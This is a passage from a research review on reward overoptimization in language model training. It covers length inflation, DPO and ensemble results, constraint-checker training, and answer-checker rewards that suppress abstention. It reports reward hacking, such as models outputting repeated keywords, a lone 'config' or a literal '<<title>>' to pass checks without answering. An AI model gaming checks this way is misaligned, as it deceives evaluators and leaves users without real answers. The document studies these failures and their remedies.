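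The problem persists with newer reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a recent learned reward model. Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens as its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on Arena-Hard too, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

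The remedy multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + 0.33·ℓ), where ℓ is the answer's length divided by the group average. An answer of twice the average length then needs a reward about 25% higher to match an average-length one. Subtracting a length penalty lets a model earn reward for being short even when the answer is bad, and multiplying avoids this. With the rescaled reward, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard at 1,178 tokens and Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score rose to 44.1, so most of the extra length had been unnecessary.

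### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train on preferences without a separate reward model. Given a pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measuring both against the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

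Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. One near exception was the largest model trained with a method called IPO, which showed little or no overoptimization. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

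Rafailov and colleagues still found overoptimization after adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and then fell, perhaps more sharply than before. Something other than length must therefore also have been getting worse.

They trace the problem to answers that don't appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contains one comparison where A is preferred to B and one where B is preferred to A. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, regardless of how much probability is left for C. A model that almost always answers C can therefore achieve the same loss as one that splits its answers between A and B.

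### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Best-of-n with the average of the five scores still overoptimized. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented this up to 12,500 samples, the most they tried. With PPO, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score.

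*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with other models. It also got similar gold scores from an ensemble that uses less compute, a single network with three separate scoring outputs.

The results were less encouraging with real human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five base models from scratch with different seeds and built several reward models from each. Ensembles that combined reward models from different base models worked best. In best-of-n summarization, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles sharing one base model and 85.3% for single reward models.

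Eisenstein and colleagues then counted specific features of the outputs, providing the most direct evidence here on unchecked properties. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in both length and the amount of text they shared with the original post.

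A third reward scored only whether a news summary agreed with its source. Under this reward, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Length therefore rose or fell depending on what the reward favored. Ensembling prevented none of these changes, because every member rewarded the same features. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that averaging enough reward models removes unbiased, independent errors but not errors the models share.

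### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

More preference data makes a better proxy, which should be safe to optimize further. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but they found no simple law for larger amounts. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain from K nats is at most σ√(2K), and they derive a second limit from the data.

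In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. The data reveals nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most an optimizer can do is find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers that the data covers. The highest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. Putting the two limits together gives

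Gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound also holds when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound.

They tested the predicted effect of the amount of training data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off into 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples each. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gain in gold reward at any n.

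These peaks grew in line with √log M. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explained 99.2%, while growth in proportion to √M explained 80.3% and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't show which logarithmic form is right. With clean labels, √log M fit better than log M for the two larger proxies. The √log M pattern also held when about a third of the labels were flipped, and when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the samples exponentially to imitate ideal KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

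In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples. The returns are modest, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

The rule specifies how the budget should grow but not where it should start, because p is unknown. A developer would have to find the peak for one dataset, using a measure they trust, and scale from there. Carrying a budget in nats over from best-of-n to PPO would also be risky, because the two methods use KL so differently. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels, and their theorem limits the possible gain but does not predict how far the gold score falls under overoptimization.

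### What a gold score can miss

The gold model also makes mistakes. If it shares a bias with the proxy, such as a bias toward long answers, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they detected less reward hacking with an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxies than with a separate language model that wasn't trained on that data. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

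A single gold score can't show which unchecked property changed. A drop in the score could come from padding, false statements or a worse tone, and a gain in one property can hide a loss in another. The evidence on length, lists and missing numbers exists only because researchers counted those features separately. These experiments also mostly test models on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether changes spread to kinds of prompts that training didn't check.

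Much of the overoptimization in these experiments also comes from checker error, because the proxy reward models are meant to score overall quality and sometimes get it wrong. A program that counts words makes almost no such errors, so these curves can't predict how training against it would change the rest of the answer.

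## Experiments with constraint checkers in instruction following

Programs that count words or look for keywords rarely make errors, so constraint following is a good setting for measuring how training against a check affects the rest of an answer. In the main experiments, models got much better at meeting constraints, including kinds they hadn't been trained on, but their answers got worse. Scores for knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady, though mathematics scores clearly fell in one set of experiments.

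### How the training works

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because models had overfitted to the 25 constraint templates in IFEval. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in mid-2025, scored below 50% on IFBench. Its 58 templates cover counting, ratios, word choice, sentence structure, formatting and copying, along with some one-off tasks. The researchers made most of the 300 test prompts by attaching these constraints to real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

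For training, they wrote another 29 templates, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They took requests from the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an openly released model, and attached up to six constraints to each, avoiding combinations that contradict each other. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. GRPO then trained the model with this reward:

R = Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

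Here vᵢ is the result of the check on constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If mᵢ and wᵢ are the same for every constraint, an answer that meets three constraints out of five gets three fifths of the maximum. No term depends on whether the answer addresses the request. Pyatkin and colleagues call this method IF-RLVR.

Their main run started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Besides the two constraint benchmarks and AlpacaEval 2, they tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

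| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 |

### Gains on unfamiliar constraints

The improvement on IFBench shows that the model learned more than the templates it trained on. Accuracy rose most, from 7.0% to 48.1%, for constraints on individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. It rose from 35.2% to 64.3% for formatting, from 13.3% to 36.7% for sentence structure and from 45.3% to 53.1% for counting.

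However, some test constraints closely resemble training ones. Both sets include a template that requires a given keyword at a specified word position in a specified sentence. IFTrain has a constraint requiring one palindrome, and IFBench has one requiring ten. The 19-point gain therefore reflects both transfer to new kinds of constraint and practice on near-copies.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested transfer more directly by leaving whole categories of constraints out of training. The model did noticeably worse on IFEval when trained without length or keyword constraints. Leaving out letter-case or formatting constraints barely changed its accuracy, which stayed around 89.65%. This may be weak evidence of transfer, because the starting model already met 82.9% of letter-case constraints and 94.2% of formatting ones. It had more room to improve on length and keywords, where it started at 68.6%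 and 79.3%.

In another test, the templates stayed the same but the numbers in them changed. For example, the training prompts might set a limit of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts a limit of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Training with more constraints per prompt also helped, and models did best with up to five or six, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

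The training method also made a large difference. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO using the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they sampled answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that missed at least one. This gave them 31,751 usable prompts.

| Starting model | IFEval after DPO | IFEval after GRPO | IFBench after DPO | IFBench after GRPO |
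|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO in every comparison, but it learned from the model's own answers, while DPO learned from answers written by other models. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, avoided this difference by sampling 64 answers per prompt from the model they were training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its IFEval score fell from 72.6 to 71.5 after DPO and to 72.1 after supervised training on answers that passed, but rose to 83.7 after their version of reinforcement learning. They attribute the failure of DPO and supervised training to a shortage of usable data, since only 40% of the prompts produced any passing answer and only 20% produced a usable pair for DPO. Neither group reported the quality of the DPO models' answers, so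 it is unclear whether a smaller gain in constraint following comes with a smaller loss in quality.

### Losses in answer quality

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts is a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The prompt's constraints require at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The overtrained model's output is a long string of the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview", repeated in bold. It doesn't attempt the problem, but a reply of this kind can meet every constraint.

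Yoon and colleagues measured this loss most systematically. They ran IF-RLVR in five settings, one with Tülu 3 8B and four with Qwen3, whose 1.7 and 4 billion parameter models were each trained with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. They trained on 95,373 of the prompts released with IFBench, each with one to five constraints, and rewarded the share of constraints met. On the IFBench test prompts, they measured constraint satisfaction as the percentage of prompts on which the answer passed the checks. They measured response quality as a score from 1 to 10 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged the answer against the request with the constraint removed.

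Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings. It fell most on word-level constraints, where satisfaction rose most and answers became much shorter. Across IFBench, the average answer from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

In one case, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but left out the markers, so it failed the check and got 5 out of 10 for quality. After IF-RLVR, the model wrote the markers and the four names without any definitions, which passed the check but got 1 out of 10 for quality.

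A drop in general quality might still be acceptable if better constraint following helped with the more varied requirements that people set. Yoon and colleagues tested this on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which score answers against written criteria, many of which a simple program can't check. Across the benchmarks' nine measures and the five settings, IF-RLVR improved on the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Nine of these improvements were in the two settings with a reasoning stage, so reasoning before answering may offer some protection.

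ComplexBench separates kinds of requirement, which makes the pattern clearer. These are averages over the five settings:

| Type of requirement in ComplexBench | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Output format and length | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Word use | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Usefulness and factual accuracy | 57.7 | 51.4 |

The score for format and length, which most closely matches the training constraints, rose in four of the five settings. The other three scores fell in every setting, including the score for word use, even though the training prompts contained many keyword constraints.

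### Whether judges penalize the constraint itself

A model that meets more constraints might get lower quality scores without having become worse at answering. The judge is given only the original request, so it may mark down an answer for odd formatting that the user asked for. Some constraints also make a good answer harder to write, such as Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet.

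Comparing the trained and original models on the same prompts removes part of this problem, because both face the same constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the original model's answers scored higher on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. But the original model also followed the constraints less often, so its answers may have scored higher because they read more naturally.

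Yoon and colleagues' results for prompts that both models passed are more informative, because a judge's dislike of constrained answers can't explain a difference in quality when both answers met the constraints. The 1.26-point fall in quality described earlier comes from these prompts. One was to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The original model gave a short, accurate explanation and got 7 out of 10. The trained model replied with the single word "config" and got 1 out of 10.

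On prompts that the original model had failed and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points. The objection is stronger here because only the trained model's answer met the constraints. However, Yoon and colleagues also designed a different reward to protect quality, and models trained with it lost only 0.28 points on the prompts they newly passed. Those prompts may have been easier, but the small drop suggests that a model can meet a constraint without losing much quality.

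The judges might also favor longer answers, which would lower the scores of the trained models, whose answers are short. Length alone doesn't decide the score, though, because the model that learned to repeat itself wrote very long answers and scored even lower.

The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is separate evidence that the training also affects unchecked prompts, since that benchmark doesn't add checkable constraints to its prompts.

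### Constraint following in released models

The OLMo 3 models offer a test outside these purpose-built experiments because the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Yoon and colleagues tested three such pairs on IFBench. In all three, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Given the request alone, the earlier checkpoint also assigned lower probability to the later checkpoint's answers than to its own.

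The institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives scores for several pairs on other benchmarks. Unlike the Instruct models, the Think model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each cell shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct (version 3.1) | 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 88.8 | 75.9 → 88.2 |
| IFBench | 29.3 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 39.7 | 28.3 → 41.6 |
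| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.3 → 40.9 | 69.7 → 59.8 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| MATH | 79.6 → 87.3 | 86.6 → 93.4 | 92.4 → 95.1 |
| MMLU | 69.1 → 69.1 | 81.9 → 80.9 | 74.8 → 77.8 |

Larger gains in constraint following did not come with larger losses in chat quality. The Think model gained the most on IFEval and IFBench, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly. The 32B Instruct model gained little on either but lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the constraint checks, because the same stage also trained the models on mathematics, code and general chat. They do show that quality can fall in a full training recipe, not only when constraints are the sole reward.

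Yoon and colleagues also compared leading commercial and open models on IFBench, this time averaging the scores of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that met more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. The models they tested both with and without constraints all did well on the plain requests, but adding a constraint lowered their quality scores, and the models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4" comes from this comparison.

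This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the training experiments. The models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show that constraint rewards caused the pattern. The comparison is also between constrained and unconstrained answers, so the objection about judges applies. The pattern still matters for rankings, because Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench. A model can therefore rise in that ranking by giving emptier answers.

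### Knowledge and mathematics

After IF-RLVR, Tülu 3's scores on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH changed by at most 2.3 points, far less than its AlpacaEval score. Guo and colleagues also found little change when they trained four models with a reward that combined constraint checks with a language model's judgment. The models' average scores on 12 general benchmarks changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points. A model can evidently keep its knowledge and problem-solving ability while giving worse answers to open-ended requests.

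The clearest evidence against this stability comes from two models that had not been post-trained, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained both on IFTrain data, rewarding only responses that met every constraint. They sampled up to 32 answers to each problem from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and counted the problems with at least one correct answer. This count fell as the constraint training went on, for every number of samples they tried from 4 to 32.

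At the same time, the models went from often opening their answers with a step-by-step derivation to usually opening with a result. On AIME problems, the trained models' most likely first word was "Answer", to which the two untrained models had given average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. When Wei and colleagues made the trained models start with a step-by-step opening, both solved more problems, so the training had left at least some of their mathematical ability intact and changed how they approached a problem. The AIME prompts had no attached constraints, so the effect of training had again spread to unchecked prompts.

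Wei and colleagues tried to prevent the change by first fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 50 correct step-by-step solutions. In the most successful version, 3.3% of AIME answers opened with a result after 70 steps of constraint training, but all answers did by step 100.

Prior training in mathematics didn't provide lasting protection either. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on constraints, its mathematics score dropped sharply during the second stage. They tried KL penalties with coefficients of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Only the strongest largely preserved the mathematics score, and it also gave the smallest gains in constraint following. (Mathematics training can harm instruction following in turn, as experiments with answer checkers show.)

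Their results for average accuracy are less alarming. In separate, longer runs of Qwen3-8B-Base on two sets of mathematics problems with attached constraints, constraint training raised accuracy from 35.9% to 37.7% on the first set and lowered it from 46.7% to 43.8% on the second. The share of answers that were both correct and compliant rose from 9.4% to 14.8% on the first set and from 10.9% to 17.1% on the second. Each training setup had only one run, so some differences between setups may be due to chance.

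The starting model probably matters. Tülu 3 had already learned to answer mathematics questions in a stable format, while a base model has no settled way of answering. Pyatkin and colleagues also ran IF-RLVR on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which afterwards scored only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute these scores to the lack of post-training, but they gave no scores from before the constraint training, so we can't tell how much of the weakness was already there.

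### What the remedies cost

Most remedies combine the constraint reward with a signal about answer quality. The two with the clearest before-and-after figures both lose a large part of the gain in constraint following.

| Measure | Before training | Constraint reward only | With added quality signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference reward, Tülu 3 8B** | | | |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
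| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| **Calibrated likelihood bonus, average of five settings** | | | |
| Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality (out of 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |

#### A preference reward

Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model trained on human preferences. If an answer earned any constraint reward, they added 1 to that reward when the model scored the answer above 7, about the average score, and subtracted 0.5 when it didn't. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

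The size of the preference bonus helps explain the drop in constraint following. If the constraint reward runs from 0 to 1, a good answer that meets one constraint out of five earns 1.2, while a stub that meets all five earns 0.5. The model therefore gains more from writing a good answer than from meeting the remaining constraints. The training setup may also account for part of the drop. The run with the preference reward lasted 1,100 steps and drew 8 samples per prompt instead of the usual 16, and there was no matching run without that reward.

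#### A calibrated likelihood bonus

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, needs no extra model. It uses the reference model to measure how probable an answer is given the request alone, which is the factor that Bayes' rule shows to be missing from the constraint reward. Rewarding this probability directly had led to repetition, so CALIF sets a target range instead:

1. Before training, sample one answer from the reference model with the constraint and one without it.
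2. Compute the average log-likelihood per token of each answer, given only the request. The constrained answer sets the lower limit and the unconstrained answer the upper limit.
3. During training, add 0.1 to the reward of any answer that falls within the range and meets at least one constraint.
4. Below the range, give only the constraint reward. Above it, give nothing, since such high likelihood may come from repetition.

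If the lower limit is above the upper limit, an answer gets the constraint reward only up to the upper limit.

Even a bonus of 0.1 can affect training. When every answer in a GRPO group meets all its constraints, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies it. The model can then learn to prefer fuller answers among those that pass.

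Both limits were needed to preserve quality on Qwen3-1.7B, which had a quality score of 3.98 before training. With both limits, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 22.2 to 28.8 and kept quality at 4.01. Without the lower limit, satisfaction reached 43.0 but quality fell to 2.16, the same as with the constraint reward alone. Without the upper limit, satisfaction reached 30.7 and quality fell to 3.51.

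Across the five settings, CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. The missing 57% or so overstates the real loss, because some of those passes would have been replies like "config". On the three benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of the 45 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol rated CALIF's answer above IF-RLVR's in 1,065 of 1,500 head-to-head comparisons on IFBench and below it in 222, with the rest counted as ties.

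Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a language model judge. On Tülu 3 8B, a larger model as judge gave slightly better quality than CALIF (5.43 versus 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9 versus 29.8). The same trade-off appeared on Qwen3-4B with reasoning. The judge had an advantage on quality because it awarded the bonus using the same instructions as the final evaluation.

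#### A check on intent

Guo and colleagues used a stricter rule. They rewarded an answer only if it passed the constraint checks and also fulfilled the purpose of the request. A language model extracted that purpose and judged whether the answer fulfilled it. To measure shortcuts, they wrote trap prompts that they did not use in training. One is a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and they counted a shortcut if the model returned "<<title>>" itself.

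Models took the shortcut on 7.6% of the traps with the intent check and 14.5% without it. When only programs checked the constraints, the rate reached 65.7%. A KL penalty did not prevent the shortcuts. The intent check seems to reduce measured constraint following only modestly. A model trained without it scored 90.0 on IFEval, while the best model trained with it, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 87.4, up from 79.5 before training.

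The quality of the judge matters more for the model's general abilities. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the general benchmarks fell by 2.3 points when it served as its own judge, and rose by 0.2 points when the 32-billion-parameter model was the judge.

#### Checking more of the request

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, widened the checked property itself. Their method, VerIF, uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model called QwQ-32B to check constraints on style and content. The reward is the average of two pass/fail scores, one for each group. After this training, the Tülu 3 model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning improved in both constraint following and chat:

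| Benchmark | Before VerIF | After VerIF |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| BBH | 67.4 | 67.9 |

The rise on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't prove that VerIF prevents the loss seen with IF-RLVR. The model whose score rose had started much lower than the one Pyatkin and colleagues trained, because it had not been through DPO, so it had more room to improve. A second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

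The way Peng and colleagues built their prompts may also have helped. They had a language model write constraints that existing answers already met, which ensures that a full answer can satisfy them. Many IFBench constraints, such as using only words with a single type of vowel, make it much harder to give a full answer.

Removing the reasoning model and keeping only the programs lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7. On CFBench, a broader test of constraint following, the score fell from 72 to 59, below the model's score of 63 before training. In this comparison, the wider check improved constraint following. But the programs couldn't check about 78% of the training constraints, so the programs-only version also had far less to learn from. Peng and colleagues did not report AlpacaEval scores for this version, so the comparison doesn't show the effect on answer quality.

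The wider check takes a lot of compute. QwQ-32B occupied eight GPUs, and scoring took about 80% of the time in each training step. A 7-billion-parameter replacement, trained on QwQ-32B's judgments, needed one GPU and gave an IFEval score of 80.0.

#### Mixing in other training

Developers can also train on constraint prompts together with other tasks. *Olmo 3* describes a training run in which the 7B Think model saw only IFEval constraints, and its AlpacaEval scores fell as its IFEval scores rose. A run that also included mathematics, code and chat reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The report attributes the high AlpacaEval score to the language model judge that scored the chat answers.

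That protection is unreliable. General chat made up about 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts for the Think models and about 29% for the Instruct models, yet it was the Instruct models whose AlpacaEval scores fell.

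## Experiments with answer checkers: abstention, calibration and instruction following

An answer matcher scores content, which a constraint checker does not, but a model still earns no reward for admitting ignorance, stating its confidence accurately or following the user's other instructions. In experiments, each of these behaviors got worse in some models as accuracy rose, but not in all of them.

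### Why guessing pays

Under the usual reward, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing would still earn more on average if the chance were one in a million.

This leads GRPO to discourage abstaining. If eight outputs to one question include one correct guess, three wrong guesses and four replies of "I don't know", the average score is 0.125, so the correct guess gets a value of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The values for the guesses add up to +1.51 and those for the abstentions to −1.51. Exact filtering would go further and remove every abstention, because none can pass.

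A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs λ and the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the break-even confidence is 50%, and the 10% guess now loses 0.8 on average. A penalty of 3 raises the break-even point to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

All this assumes that the question has a right answer. If it has none, every output fails the check and the model learns nothing from the group. Standard mathematics datasets are meant to include only answerable problems. If a model trained on them starts answering unanswerable questions, training has changed its behavior on unchecked prompts.

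### Refusing unanswerable questions

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this kind of spread. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, adding an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems from the UMWP dataset, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (such as "where are all aliens located?") and 246 altered competition problems.

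Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Refusal rates were already low before training, averaging 20% at most, and training removed most of the remaining refusals.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model, o3-mini, wrote these, for instance by deleting a number that the solution needs. On these problems, the model being trained earned the reward only by answering "I don't know." Each cell below gives the result after standard training, then the result after training that included the unanswerable problems.

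| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Refusals, SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Refusals, altered problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |

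The smallest model barely improved on the mathematical sets until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its data, when its average refusal rate jumped to about 90%. Accuracy fell more on 40 harder competition problems, where the four models lost between 3 and 10 points. When half the data was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

All the unanswerable training problems were mathematical, yet the models also began refusing factual questions in SelfAware. The return of refusals therefore spread to unchecked prompts, as their earlier loss had. The models clearly still distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems in mathematics, but Song and colleagues didn't test whether they could do so for factual questions. They included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware.

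Song and colleagues also argue that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. Their reward gives little reason to expect this, because "I don't know" still received no reward on a hard problem that had an answer, so guessing still had a higher expected reward. The training rewarded models for spotting defective questions. SelfAware can't separate that skill from knowing one's own limits, because its unanswerable questions, such as where all the aliens are, are ones nobody can answer.

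(The labels were imperfect too. In a manual review, about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems failed to meet the standard, so the checker may sometimes have rewarded a refusal where an answer existed.)

### Attempts and calibration on factual questions

Song and colleagues had no control model trained on the same problems without the checker's reward. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to having one in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models on factual questions, and in two of the three model families they included a model that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning alone.

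They counted a question as unattempted if they could not extract an answer from the output, and they measured accuracy and calibration only on questions that all the models being compared had attempted. They measured calibration with expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped answers into bands by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every band.

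| Model | Unattempted questions | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | | | |
| Chat model | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Supervised reasoning model | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | | | |
| Chat model | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Supervised reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
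| **DeepSeek** | | | |
| V3, chat model | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The question sets differed in size between model families, so the counts are comparable only within a family. In the 14B family, the reinforcement learning model attempted about 1,000 more questions than the chat model but was no more accurate on the questions they both attempted. If it got 10% of the extra questions right, it would add about 100 correct answers and 900 wrong ones, and its score would rise on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. Tu and colleagues therefore want every accuracy figure reported with the number of unattempted questions, the accuracy on shared questions and a measure of calibration.

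The supervised model left just as few questions unattempted, so reinforcement learning on the model itself isn't necessary for this change. Answer checking may still have contributed indirectly, because the supervised models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, whose own training rewarded correct answers, and they may have picked up its readiness to answer.

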